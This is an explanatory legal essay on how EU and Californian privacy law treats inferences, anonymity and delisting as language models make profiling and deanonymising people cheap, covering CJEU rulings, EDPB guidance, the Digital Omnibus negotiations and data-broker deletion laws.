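A man identified in the judgment as OT ran an environmental organisation that received public money. In February 2018 Lithuania's Chief Official Ethics Commission found that he had broken the law by not filing a declaration of private interests. The declaration had to include the name and employer of the person filing and of any spouse, cohabitee or partner. It also had to list gifts worth more than €150, transactions worth more than €3,000, and relatives or acquaintances who might create a conflict of interest. The law required the commission to publish most of this on its website.

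OT argued that the law did not apply to him, and that publication would invade his privacy and the privacy of the people he would have to name. The Lithuanian court hearing his case added that a partner's name could reveal that an official lived with someone of the same sex. This point was hypothetical because OT had not filed a declaration.

Lithuanian law barred the commission from publishing "special personal data", including information about a person's sex life. But it let the commission publish the name of an official's partner, and readers could often infer the official's sexual orientation from that name.

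The CJEU first considered whether fighting corruption justified the publication. It found that naming partners went too far, because the website could have written "spouse" or "partner" beside the relevant interests. It also observed that anyone could combine the published details into a detailed picture of a person's private life, the same concern that led American judges to the mosaic theory.

### From a name to sexual orientation

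Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or religion, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. Advocate General Pikamäe, who gave the Court an independent opinion on the case, noted that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link than "revealing" does. On that reading, Article 9 would protect deduced political opinions but not deduced sexual orientation.

The CJEU rejected the distinction between data "revealing" a trait and data "concerning" it. The GDPR defines data "concerning" health as data that "reveal" information about a person's health, so the two words do not mark a consistent difference. The Court also reasoned that the stricter protection would lose its effect if it excluded data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. It therefore held that Article 9 covers data from which someone can learn a person's sexual orientation by comparison or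 deduction.

A company can often process ordinary personal data on the basis of its "legitimate interests", provided that the person's own interests do not outweigh them. Article 9 does not allow this for sensitive data. It prohibits processing such data, including merely storing it, unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", or a substantial public interest set out in a proportionate law. Lithuania could have tried to rely on the public interest exception, but the Court had already found the publication of partners' names excessive.

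Deducing a man's sexual orientation from his husband's name takes no effort. But the Court did not limit its rule to easy deductions, and later cases involved less certain ones.

### Browsing histories and medicine orders

Facebook collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked that data to their accounts. Germany's competition authority objected, and the dispute reached the CJEU as *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Some of the sites dealt with Article 9 subjects, as a political party's website does. A visitor to such a site might support the party or just be curious. JD Supra reports that Advocate General Rantos doubted it was relevant, or always possible, to separate people interested in a subject from people who belong to the group.

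The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if the data allow someone to learn a sensitive fact about the user or anyone else, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people from the consequences of exposure. An employer who wrongly believes that someone is gay can still discriminate against them, and a company with no interest in its users' religion may later find a use for it.

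The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies.

The next case, *Lindenapotheke*, concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon. A rival pharmacist sued, arguing that customers had not explicitly consented to the use of their health data. Each order contained a name, an address and a product, but the customer may have been buying the medicine for someone else.

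Advocate General Szpunar thought that orders for medicine should not count as health data if they supported "only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions" about the customer's health (Fratini and Lo Tauro, 2024). The CJEU (2024) disagreed and held that the orders were health data even if the medicine was only probably for the customer. It also held that national law may let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR. That could help enforcement, because a competitor may notice a breach that customers overlook.

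### Does Article 9 cover almost everything people write?

The law firm Baker McKenzie reads these rulings to mean that the "mere possibility" of a sensitive inference triggers the prohibition. If so, the scope of Article 9 depends on how much the reader can infer. Much of what Du and colleagues' system inferred about active Reddit users was sensitive, though not all of it would fall under Article 9. Better models would turn more existing, ordinary text into special category data.

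Suppose a woman writes on the cycling forum in April: "No wine or soft cheese for me until October, so at least let me enjoy the bike. Which saddle should I get?" Applying the CJEU's rules to this invented post takes four steps:

1. The post is personal data if the writer is identifiable, which is a separate question for a pseudonymous account.
2. Doctors commonly advise pregnant women to avoid alcohol and some soft cheeses, and the dates fit, so a reader could deduce that she is pregnant. That is health information. She may have made a bet with a friend instead, but after *Lindenapotheke* the deduction need not be certain.
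3. The forum has no interest in her health, but after *Meta Platforms* its purpose is irrelevant.
4. She chose to publish the post, so the exception for data "manifestly made public" might apply. The CJEU interprets that exception strictly and asks whether the person intended "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action" to make the data public. She clearly meant to publish a question about saddles. It is much less clear that she meant to publish her pregnancy.

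If the exception does not apply, the forum needs her explicit consent to store a question about saddles. Its archive probably contains thousands of similar posts that it cannot identify, so the rule on mixed data could make the whole archive unlawful. Regulators could hardly enforce such a rule against every forum, so they would have to choose their targets, and people would not know when Article 9 protected them in practice.

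This difficulty is only about how to treat the posts before anyone has analysed them. Once a company has drawn the inference and made a list of forum users headed "probably pregnant", that list is health data however the company compiled it, even if half the women on it are not pregnant.

In July 2026, the CJEU set something of a limit on what counts as health data. In *NADA Austria*, four athletes objected to Austrian anti-doping bodies publishing their bans online. The CJEU (2026) held that a ban is not in principle health data. It found that even the name of the banned substance generally reveals too little about an athlete's health, but can become health data when combined with other information about the athlete. The Court gave the example of someone who took the substance for a medical condition without applying for permission.

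| Case | Data | Possible deduction | Special category data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OT* | Partner's name | Sexual orientation | Yes |
| *Meta Platforms* | Visits to websites and apps | Politics, health and other Article 9 traits | Yes, if the data allow the deduction |
| *Lindenapotheke* | Orders for non-prescription medicine | Illness | Yes |
| *NADA Austria* | Doping ban | Health | In principle, no |
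| *NADA Austria* | Doping ban and name of substance | Health | Only if other information makes the deduction possible |

After *NADA Austria*, the "mere possibility" reading looks too broad, but the Court did not explain which other information counts. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) advises organisations to consider other public data and ask what an average reader could connect. An average reader can connect far more with a language model than without one, so any limit based on what readers can plausibly deduce will shift as models improve.

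A limit based on purpose would be more stable. It would exempt the forum but cover a company that runs a model over the forum to find pregnant women. The CJEU rejected that approach in *Meta Platforms*, and there is good reason to be wary of it, because a company may change its purpose later. But the Court's approach also has a drawback, because it treats the forum and the company alike.

The law professor Daniel Solove draws a more radical conclusion in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). He argues that because almost any data can support sensitive inferences, the law should regulate harm and risk instead of special categories. Engelmann and Nissenbaum's defence of the categories is a good reply when the inference is dubious, such as inferring depression from the colours in someone's photos. It does not help with the saddle post, because the link between soft cheese and pregnancy is real and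 well known.

### Weaker protection for age, location and income

None of the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues asked models to guess is on the Article 9 list of special category data, although attributes such as age, location and income are personal data. A few of the eight can still indicate something on the list. A place of birth may suggest ethnic origin, and a relationship may reveal sexual orientation if the partner's name is known.

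A company that infers that a forum user lives in Leeds and earns little therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis, often its legitimate interests. That requirement still restricts companies. In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU held that Facebook could not rely on legitimate interests to process users' data for personalised advertising without their consent, partly because users could not reasonably expect it. But a test based on expectations may weaken as profiling becomes familiar. One reading of Justice Alito's opinion in *Jones* had the same problem.

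The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so it may not apply to someone who pays a few cents to profile a neighbour out of private curiosity.

### Seeing and correcting an inference

People can use their GDPR rights against an inference only if the inference is itself their personal data. The CJEU's early case law suggested that it might not be. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the legal analysis officials had written about their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have errors corrected, and that they could not check a legal analysis in this way.

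The CJEU took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017), where an Irish trainee accountant had asked for his script after failing an exam. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments linked to a person by their content, purpose or effect. A guess at someone's income easily meets that test.

The right to correct an assessment is narrower. The CJEU said a candidate could not use it to replace wrong answers after the exam, but could complain if someone had mixed up the scripts or if the comments did not accurately record the examiner's evaluation. A company might similarly argue that its score accurately records what its model calculated, even if the person disagrees with the result.

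| Right | Does it reach inferences? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes | The person has to know which company to ask |
| Correction | Yes, if they are inaccurate | Predictions and opinions are hard to disprove |
| Objection | Yes, if the company relies on legitimate interests or a public task | The company may continue if it has compelling grounds, except for direct marketing |
| Portability (taking one's data to another service) | No | It covers only data the person provided |
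| Protection from automated decisions | Sometimes | The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects |

EU regulators interpret "provided" to include observed data, such as the heart rate a fitness tracker records, but not a health score the company derives from it. A customer who changes services can therefore take the heart rate readings but not the score.

The right of access also takes effort to use, because people have to guess which companies have profiled them and ask each one separately. A court may treat bulk requests made for money as an abuse of rights. In July 2026, according to ICTRecht, a Dutch court dismissed four claims on this ground from a man who had sent about 90 access requests in 18 months and regularly demanded compensation. The ruling is unlikely to affect someone who simply wants to see their data.

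### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone. A firm that only calculates scores could argue that Article 22 doesn't cover it because its customers make the decisions. The CJEU closed most of this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), in which a lender had refused someone a loan after a German credit agency supplied a poor score. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

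The same reasoning could apply to the letting agent whose software guessed an applicant's income from her forum posts. If the agent relies heavily on the guess, the firm that produced it may have to comply with Article 22, but the article probably does not apply if the agent gives real weight to her payslips and references.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims trade secrecy has to submit the information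 to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

A language model's guess is hard to explain faithfully, since the reasons the model gives may not be what produced it. Showing how different data would change the result is easier. The company could remove the applicant's comments about money and run the model again for a few cents.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, then both at the University of Oxford, argued that data protection law controls the data companies collect much better than the conclusions companies draw. They thought existing rights were too weak and proposed a new one covering "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and are used to make important decisions.

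A company would have to justify such an inference in advance. It would need to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and to state whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

An insurer inferring depression from the colours in people's photos would struggle to meet any of these conditions. The letting agent's case is less clear-cut, because income is relevant to whether someone can pay the rent. But old forum posts are a questionable basis for judging income, and it was the trait GPT-4 guessed least accurately in Staab and colleagues' test.

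One objection to the proposal is that people disagree about which inferences are acceptable, so regulators would have to make moral judgments with little guidance. A method that is reliable on average can also be wrong about the person who complains. Disclosing the justification may expose trade secrets, and the right could restrict journalists, whose work includes drawing damaging inferences that are hard to verify. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right would have to be balanced against interests such as trade secrecy and journalism.

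It is also unclear how much the new right would add. The GDPR already requires processing to be fair and personal data to be accurate, and *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* have since strengthened the rules on scores. The proposal's main advantage is that the company would have to justify an inference before using it, whereas under current law people often have to discover the inference first. The EU has not adopted the proposal.

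### The Digital Omnibus

In 2025 the European Commission came close to proposing the opposite. An early draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, would have limited special category data to information that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that under this draft, the statement "I am Muslim" would have kept its protection, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic would have lost it.

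This would have solved the forum's problem, since a question about saddles does not directly reveal a pregnancy. But it would also have removed the stricter protection from traits that companies infer by profiling, just as models were making such profiling easy. *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that the final proposal of November 19, 2025 left the definition unchanged.

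The proposal did include a new exception to Article 9 for AI. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supports the exception, describes it as covering sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training. Developers have reason to want it because any large collection of text contains sensitive details that they cannot fully separate out. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objects that sensitive data could stay in an AI system whenever removing them would take disproportionate effort, weakening protection for both explicit and inferred data. An exception for incidental data should not help a company that sets out to infer people's health.

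EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and make AI training easier. Rudl's article on the position for the German site netzpolitik.org is titled *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), or "More AI training, less data protection."

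The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Unless the two sides agree on a change, the CJEU's broad reading of Article 9 remains the law.

### California's approach

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses, settled by statute a question that the CJEU had to work out in *YS* and *Nowak*. It defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences, even if the business derived them from public information. The business does not have to reveal its algorithm.

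California law lets consumers limit how a business uses their sensitive information, unless the business collects or processes it without the aim of inferring characteristics about them. The forum could therefore store the saddle post freely, but a business that used the post to identify pregnant customers could not rely on this exemption. This rule avoids treating all text as sensitive, but it gives people less control over inferences once a business has made them. The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, so the business could delete the post on request and argue that it may keep the conclusion that its author is pregnant.

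## When text counts as anonymous under the GDPR

The GDPR covers information about an "identified or identifiable" person and does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the law, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". That depends on the cost, the time required, the technology available and how it is developing.

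The GDPR's scope therefore depends on effort, and under recital 26 text gains legal protection when its author becomes easier to identify. In American law, easier access has instead weakened protection based on practical obscurity. Judge Garland saw less to protect in convictions that anyone could find on Google.

### Breyer and the visitor logs

Patrick Breyer visited several websites run by German federal institutions. To deter and prosecute attacks, most of the sites logged each visitor's IP address (the number that directs data to a computer), along with the pages they opened, their search terms and the time. Breyer's internet provider assigned him a new address each time he connected. The provider could tell whose address it was, but the government could not. Breyer sued to stop the government from storing his addresses after each visit.

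German lawyers disagreed about whose knowledge counted. Some thought the addresses were personal data for everyone, because the provider could identify Breyer. Others thought the addresses were personal data only for an organisation that could identify him without disproportionate effort.

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU held that website visitors' dynamic IP addresses could be personal data even if the German government did not hold all the information needed to identify them. But a way of identifying someone does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and man-power", as quoted in *Breyer*, an article from SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The addresses were personal data because the government could use legal channels to obtain the internet provider's information after a cyberattack.

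A language model would have made little difference to Breyer's case, because it cannot deduce from an IP address alone who was using that address on a given afternoon. But written text often contains the clues needed to identify a person.

### Comments sent to Deloitte

The CJEU applied the test to written text in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged the sale of Spain's Banco Popular in 2017, at the expense of its shareholders and some creditors. Before deciding whether to compensate them, the SRB asked for their comments. They had to prove their identity and what they had owned, then answered seven questions in an online form.

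The SRB received 23,822 comments, most of them duplicates, from 2,855 people. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code instead of a name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Replacing identifying details and keeping the key separately is called pseudonymisation. Five people complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte.

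The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The EDPS appealed to the CJEU. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the CJEU interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

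The CJEU first held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so the EDPS did not have to analyse each comment's content, purpose and effect. Any forum post that gives an opinion therefore relates to its author, and whether it counts as anonymous depends only on whether anyone can identify them.

The EDPS argued that pseudonymised data remain personal for everyone as long as a key exists. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, supported this view. The CJEU rejected it, holding that the comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could neither undo the SRB's safeguards nor identify the authors in other ways, "such as cross-checking with other factors".

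The CJEU did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified the commenters. When Deloitte received the comments in 2019, comparing them by hand with what the bank's shareholders had written elsewhere would have been slow. A model could do it much faster today, though short answers to set questions may contain few clues. The SRB had also given each comment its own code, so Deloitte could not tell which comments came from the same person. A forum archive usually keeps all of a user's posts together, which makes identification much easier.

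Finally, the CJEU held that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. People need to know this before they decide to comment, and at that point the SRB knew who they were. A forum that collects email addresses and plans to give its posts to a research company must likewise tell users when they sign up, even if it will remove usernames first.

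### A forum archive at two prices

Suppose the invented forum, which has a million users, closes and deletes its members' email addresses. A university library in the EU keeps the posts, with a random number in place of each username. If the forum were still online, anyone could search for a sentence from a post and find its author's username. Identifying one person takes 20 hours of skilled work and costs $1,000, so trying to identify everyone would take 20 million hours and cost $1 billion.

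At that price, the library can reasonably argue that the archive is anonymous, because few people would spend half a working week identifying a stranger. But this argument fits poorly with the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for public comment until October 30 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would bother, because motives are hard to prove and can change. It also wants organisations to weigh the value of identifying someone against the cost, and each of 100 forum users is worth $10,000 to an investigator.

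The draft guidelines also treat a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Under this test, the 100 valuable users could make the whole archive personal data even if identifying each of them cost $1,000. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a court might have accepted the library's argument when identification cost that much.

If an AI agent does the work for $1 to $4 per person, as in the experiments by Lermen and colleagues, trying everyone would cost $1 million to $4 million, and trying one person would cost no more than $4. It would be hard to call that disproportionate. Avoiding AI itself would not change this for the library if its readers can use an agent, and the EDPB also counts services that someone could hire.

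The library might still argue that the agent's guesses are too unreliable. The EDPB accepts that a method does not count if its user cannot tell which results are right. Its example is someone who infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but cannot know whose. A system that attaches a confidence score to each name may give its user a way to tell. Low recall would not help the library, because the EDPB considers a method successful even if it works on only one person. Low precision is a better argument, since a broad search of strangers' accounts can produce mostly wrong names. That argument is weaker when the person searching already has a shortlist of suspects.

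Forbidding readers to identify anyone would help only a little. *Breyer* excludes methods that the law prohibits, but the EDPB says a contract does not count as a law. Even a legal ban may not be enough if there is evidence that people ignore it, that nobody enforces it, or that breaking it is worth the risk. The library would have trouble detecting a reader who pasted a few posts into a model at home.

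The archive can thus become personal data without any change to the file. The EDPB says this happens whenever the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and it expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of identifying people.

The draft also proposes a more technical check with three criteria. Data that meet all three are anonymous, while data that fail any of them need closer examination.

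| Criterion | What the data must not allow | How the archive could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | Finding a unique combination of details about one person | Only one user is a nurse who cycles and keeps bees |
| No linkage | Matching a person's record to other data about them | She describes the same bees on a blog under her own name |
| No inference | Deducing something specific about a person that could affect them | Her posting times suggest that she works nights |

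The third criterion does not cover general knowledge. If the archive shows that nurses often cycle to work, a reader might guess that a particular nurse outside the archive does too, but that guess would not make the archive personal data.

### The library's new duties

Once the archive is personal data, the library has duties that it did not have when it received the file.

| Duty | What the library has to do |
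|---|---|
| Legal basis | Find a lawful ground for keeping the posts, and an exception for any special category data |
| Information | Tell users about the archive, or publish a notice if contacting them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort |
| Individual rights | Answer requests from people who can show which posts are theirs, unless an exemption applies |
| Security | Protect the file and report leaks that put people at risk |
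| Sharing | Have a lawful ground for giving the file to anyone else |

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, the library does not have to identify people just to meet these duties, if it has no other reason to identify them. Without that rule, it would have to use an AI agent to identify a million people so that it could tell them it held their posts. The GDPR also has lighter rules for archives and research, so the library could probably keep the file if it restricted access. It would have much more trouble justifying a public download.

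### Who bears the risk for old datasets

Many datasets published as anonymous have been online for years. Under the EDPB's draft, an organisation becomes accountable for processing such a dataset once the people in it are identifiable again. This places the risk on current holders, including anyone who downloaded a file relying on its publisher's description of it as anonymous. The EDPB recommends rechecking anonymised data periodically, but only as good practice.

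Under a footnote in the draft guidelines, organisations are not expected to reassess datasets they judged anonymous using the previous guidance, from 2014. This spares them a lot of paperwork, but relying on it is risky because a footnote cannot override the law's definition of personal data. If a cheap agent can now identify people in a 2015 dataset, a court could still find that the dataset contains personal data.

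The original publisher's position depends partly on whether the file is still available. In the SRB case, the CJEU said that data can become personal for the sender too when the sender makes them available to people who can identify someone from them. A website that still offers an old dataset makes it available again with every download. A publisher that withdrew its file years ago has a better defence, because recital 26 refers to the technology available at the time of the processing, along with technological developments. Anyone publishing detailed film ratings after 2008 could have learned of the risk from the Netflix attack, but it would have been much harder to foresee that software would soon read a person's comments and work out who wrote them.

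The people in the data bear any remaining risk. A regulator can fine a publisher but cannot retrieve every copy, and some copies will be outside the EU or with private individuals whom the GDPR might not cover.

### Is an AI model anonymous?

A model trained on personal data may itself contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board said that such models are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it, or obtain such data by querying it, even unintentionally. Regulators have to assess each model individually.

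This test may be hard for the strongest current models to pass. Claude Fable 5.2 could name who wrote many Reddit comments and anonymous reviews without searching the web, so it had evidently learned a good deal about those writers. A model that is not anonymous can still be legal, but its developer needs a legal basis for the personal data in it.

Developers also need a legal basis for collecting the text. The IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, says in a summary of the EDPB's web scraping guidelines that the GDPR covers collecting and storing personal data for training.

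### Changing the definition of personal data

The European Commission wanted the GDPR itself to make clear when pseudonymised data are personal. As Millendorf explains in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. The information also would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

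The Commission said it was taking account of the SRB judgment, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The first part of its revised definition resembles the judgment, but the rule on later recipients contradicts it. A company could hold coded records it could not decode, sell them to a customer who could, and argue that it had never handled personal data.

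The best argument for the change is that an organisation with no way of identifying people cannot contact them or answer their requests. The CJEU made a similar point in the SRB case, saying that duties which depend on knowing who someone is cannot bind an organisation that cannot find out. Truth on the Market supports the change and complains that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv also favours reform, and said in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus had taken a step in completely the wrong direction when EU governments backed away from simplifying the GDPR.

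The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the new definition in a joint opinion. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi welcomed the governments' removal of several of the proposal's "most dangerous changes" but still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package.

For forum posts and similar text, the new definition might have mattered less than either side expected. It would have exempted organisations that lacked the means to identify people, but almost any organisation can now use an AI agent to try for a few dollars. Organisations differ less and less in what they can find out from the same text. The definition would have mattered more for records like Breyer's IP addresses, where identification depends on a key that a model cannot guess.

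The presidency of the Council of the EU, then held by Cyprus, deleted the change from EU governments' version of the law in the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of February 20. By April, a majority of national delegations supported the deletion, according to a Council note. In comments collected in *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed keeping the definition as the CJEU interprets it. Poland also welcomed the deletion but was open to addressing the problem in some other way.

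White reports that the governments' October position leaves the definition unchanged and adds standards for pseudonymisation. During the drafting, the Council of the EU also added a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to someone who can identify the people in them. The Commission's proposal would have protected people least in that situation. In the European Parliament, the industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Parliament could still try to revive the new definition in its negotiations with the governments.

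## Delisting and data-broker deletion: laws that make people harder to find

Some laws leave personal information public but are meant to restore the effort it once took to find. In Europe, people can make a search engine stop linking their names to old or irrelevant pages. California lets residents order data brokers to delete records about them, and New Jersey lets judges and police officers stop others from publishing their home addresses.

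### Google Spain and the newspaper archive

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices announcing a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices in the paper's online archive. The newspaper refused to remove them because a government ministry had ordered their publication, so he asked Google to remove the links.

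In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU ruled that Google had to stop showing links to old newspaper notices about Mario Costeja González's debts when people searched for his name, unless the Spanish court found that the public had a special interest in those links. The notices were true and lawful, and they could stay on the newspaper's website.

The Court reasoned that a search for a name produces a "structured overview" of someone's life, joining facts that people could otherwise have connected "only with great difficulty", if at all. In the rap sheet case, Justice Stevens had drawn much the same distinction between scattered records and a single summary. But his ruling let the government withhold a summary it had compiled itself, while the European ruling restricts what a private company can include in its summary.

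Google argued that González should take his complaint to the newspaper, which had chosen to put the notices online. The CJEU answered that other sites can easily copy a page, that some publishers are outside EU law, and that an exemption for journalism may protect a newspaper but probably not a search engine. It also thought a link in the results for a name could invade privacy more than the original page, because it brings the page to people who would not otherwise have found it. The court did not require González to show that the links had harmed him.

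### What delisting leaves in place

A person requests delisting by sending the search engine the page's address, the name people search for and the reasons for removal. Google says in its *Right to be forgotten overview* that professional reviewers examine requests by hand, considering the person's role in public life and the age, source and sensitivity of the information. But a Milan court found Google's replies too standardised and automated and ordered it to overhaul the process by November 15, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*.

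The GDPR has made objections easier than they were in González's case. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026) explains that the search engine must show compelling grounds for keeping a link. The search engine should normally remove links to a staff directory that lists someone who left the company ten years ago, or to an embarrassing forum post by a 14-year-old, but it may keep a link to an article about a senior official's recent corruption scandal.

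Delisting affects only searches for a person's name, so the same page can still appear when someone uses other keywords. Google also does not apply European delistings to its services for countries outside the EU.

These gaps matter more when an AI agent does the searching. A landlord who searches for an applicant's name and finds nothing will usually stop there. An agent could also search for debt auctions in the applicant's home town and look for the name in the pages it finds. It could also use the newspaper's own archive search, which the ruling does not cover. Delisting still creates some work, because an agent without a lead has to try many subjects. Two hundred searches would take a person about a day at two or three minutes each, but software can run many of them at once.

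### Does delisting reach AI answers?

The reasoning in *Google Spain* fits chatbots well, because a written answer about a named person is even more of a structured overview than a list of links. The GDPR's rights to erasure and objection also apply beyond search engines. ITPro's *ChatGPT needs ‘right to be forgotten’ tools to survive, Italian regulators demand* reported that in 2023 Italy's regulator told OpenAI to let people have personal information about them corrected, whether or not they used ChatGPT.

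OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a procedure much like Google's. People must supply links to chats that mention them, reasons for removal and proof of identity. A successful request keeps the information out of ChatGPT's answers but has no effect on websites or search engines. Someone who wants an old debt forgotten may therefore have to persuade each search engine and AI company separately, and has nobody to send a request to if an investigator runs a model privately.

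Blocking a chatbot from printing a person's name could also protect that person against deanonymisation, since the chatbot could not name them as the author of an anonymous post. However, a simple block would affect everyone else with that name, and the chatbot might still describe the person closely enough to identify them.

Two German decisions make it harder for AI companies to argue that they only pass on what other websites say. In a preliminary ruling, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams (UTS, 2026). Weeks later, Germany's media regulators decided that AI search summaries and chatbot answers are the provider's own content, PYMNTS reports. Neither decision was about delisting true information. If a summary is the company's own content, the company might even have a stronger free-expression defence than an ordinary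 search engine.

Delisting does not help when a model invents the information, because there may be no page to delist. ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children, and mixed this with details resembling his real life. His complaint is now with Ireland's data protection regulator, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

### Ella and the people-search sites

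*Brokering Safety*, by Sharma, Kadri and Adler, describes a woman it calls Ella, whose former boyfriend stalked her and came after her with a weapon. She moved to another city, stopped using the internet, and changed her name, phone number and career, but he kept finding her. Her information repeatedly appeared on people-search sites, where data brokers sell reports for as little as a few dollars. She spent hundreds of hours trying to get her information removed.

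Ella did not know how he had found her parents' contact details, so her account does not prove that he used a broker. The evidence is more direct for Vance Boelter, whom prosecutors charged with killing a Minnesota legislator and her husband in 2025. Police found a handwritten list of 11 people-search sites in his car, with notes on their prices and how much detail they gave, according to *Brokered Violence* (Adler, Kadri and Sharma, 2025).

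Sharma and colleagues propose a national register that abuse victims could join with one sworn statement and no police report. Every broker would then have to stop selling identifiable information about them, including information from public records, and check new data so that the information did not reappear. Brokers would also have to hide records that reveal a victim indirectly, such as a roommate's address, and warn the companies they buy data from and sell it to. Victims could sue brokers that failed to comply.

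A register of people in hiding would be dangerous if it leaked. The proposal would store identifiers as hashes, which are scrambled codes that a broker can compare with its own records. Hashing alone is weak protection because a computer can quickly try all billion possible nine-digit social security numbers. The proposal also adds cryptographic methods that would let a broker find matches without seeing the rest of the register. Someone like Ella would still have to give the system both her old and new names for it to find all her records, and the connection between those names is what she most needs to hide.

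### California's Delete Act

Under California's law, any resident, not just an abuse victim, can submit a single deletion request through the state's Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP). Since August 2026, registered brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days, delete the records of people who have signed up, and keep deleting new ones. A request can take about 90 days to have full effect, because a broker may not see it for 45 days and then has another 45 to act on it.

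Mass deletion saves people a lot of effort. A recent count found 522 brokers on the state's register, and contacting them individually would take about 130 hours at 15 minutes each. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) calls mass deletion "paradigm-changing" and says Connecticut will soon introduce something similar, but warns that an insecure deletion tool could put people at risk.

California's Delete Act covers any personal information a broker holds about a consumer, including inferences, which makes it broader than the state's ordinary right to deletion. So a broker should have to delete its guess that someone is pregnant, along with the purchase records behind it. Deletion also leaves the broker with less to sell to government agencies.

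The largest gap is that the Act exempts publicly available information, such as property deeds and voter registrations, which can reveal where someone lives. It also exempts data that a company collected directly from its own customers. Sharma and colleagues add that 45 days is far too long for someone in danger, and that people cannot sue a broker that ignores them. Brokers do have to repeat the deletion, so Sharma and colleagues are too harsh when they say the Act imposes no continuing duty to keep deleted data out.

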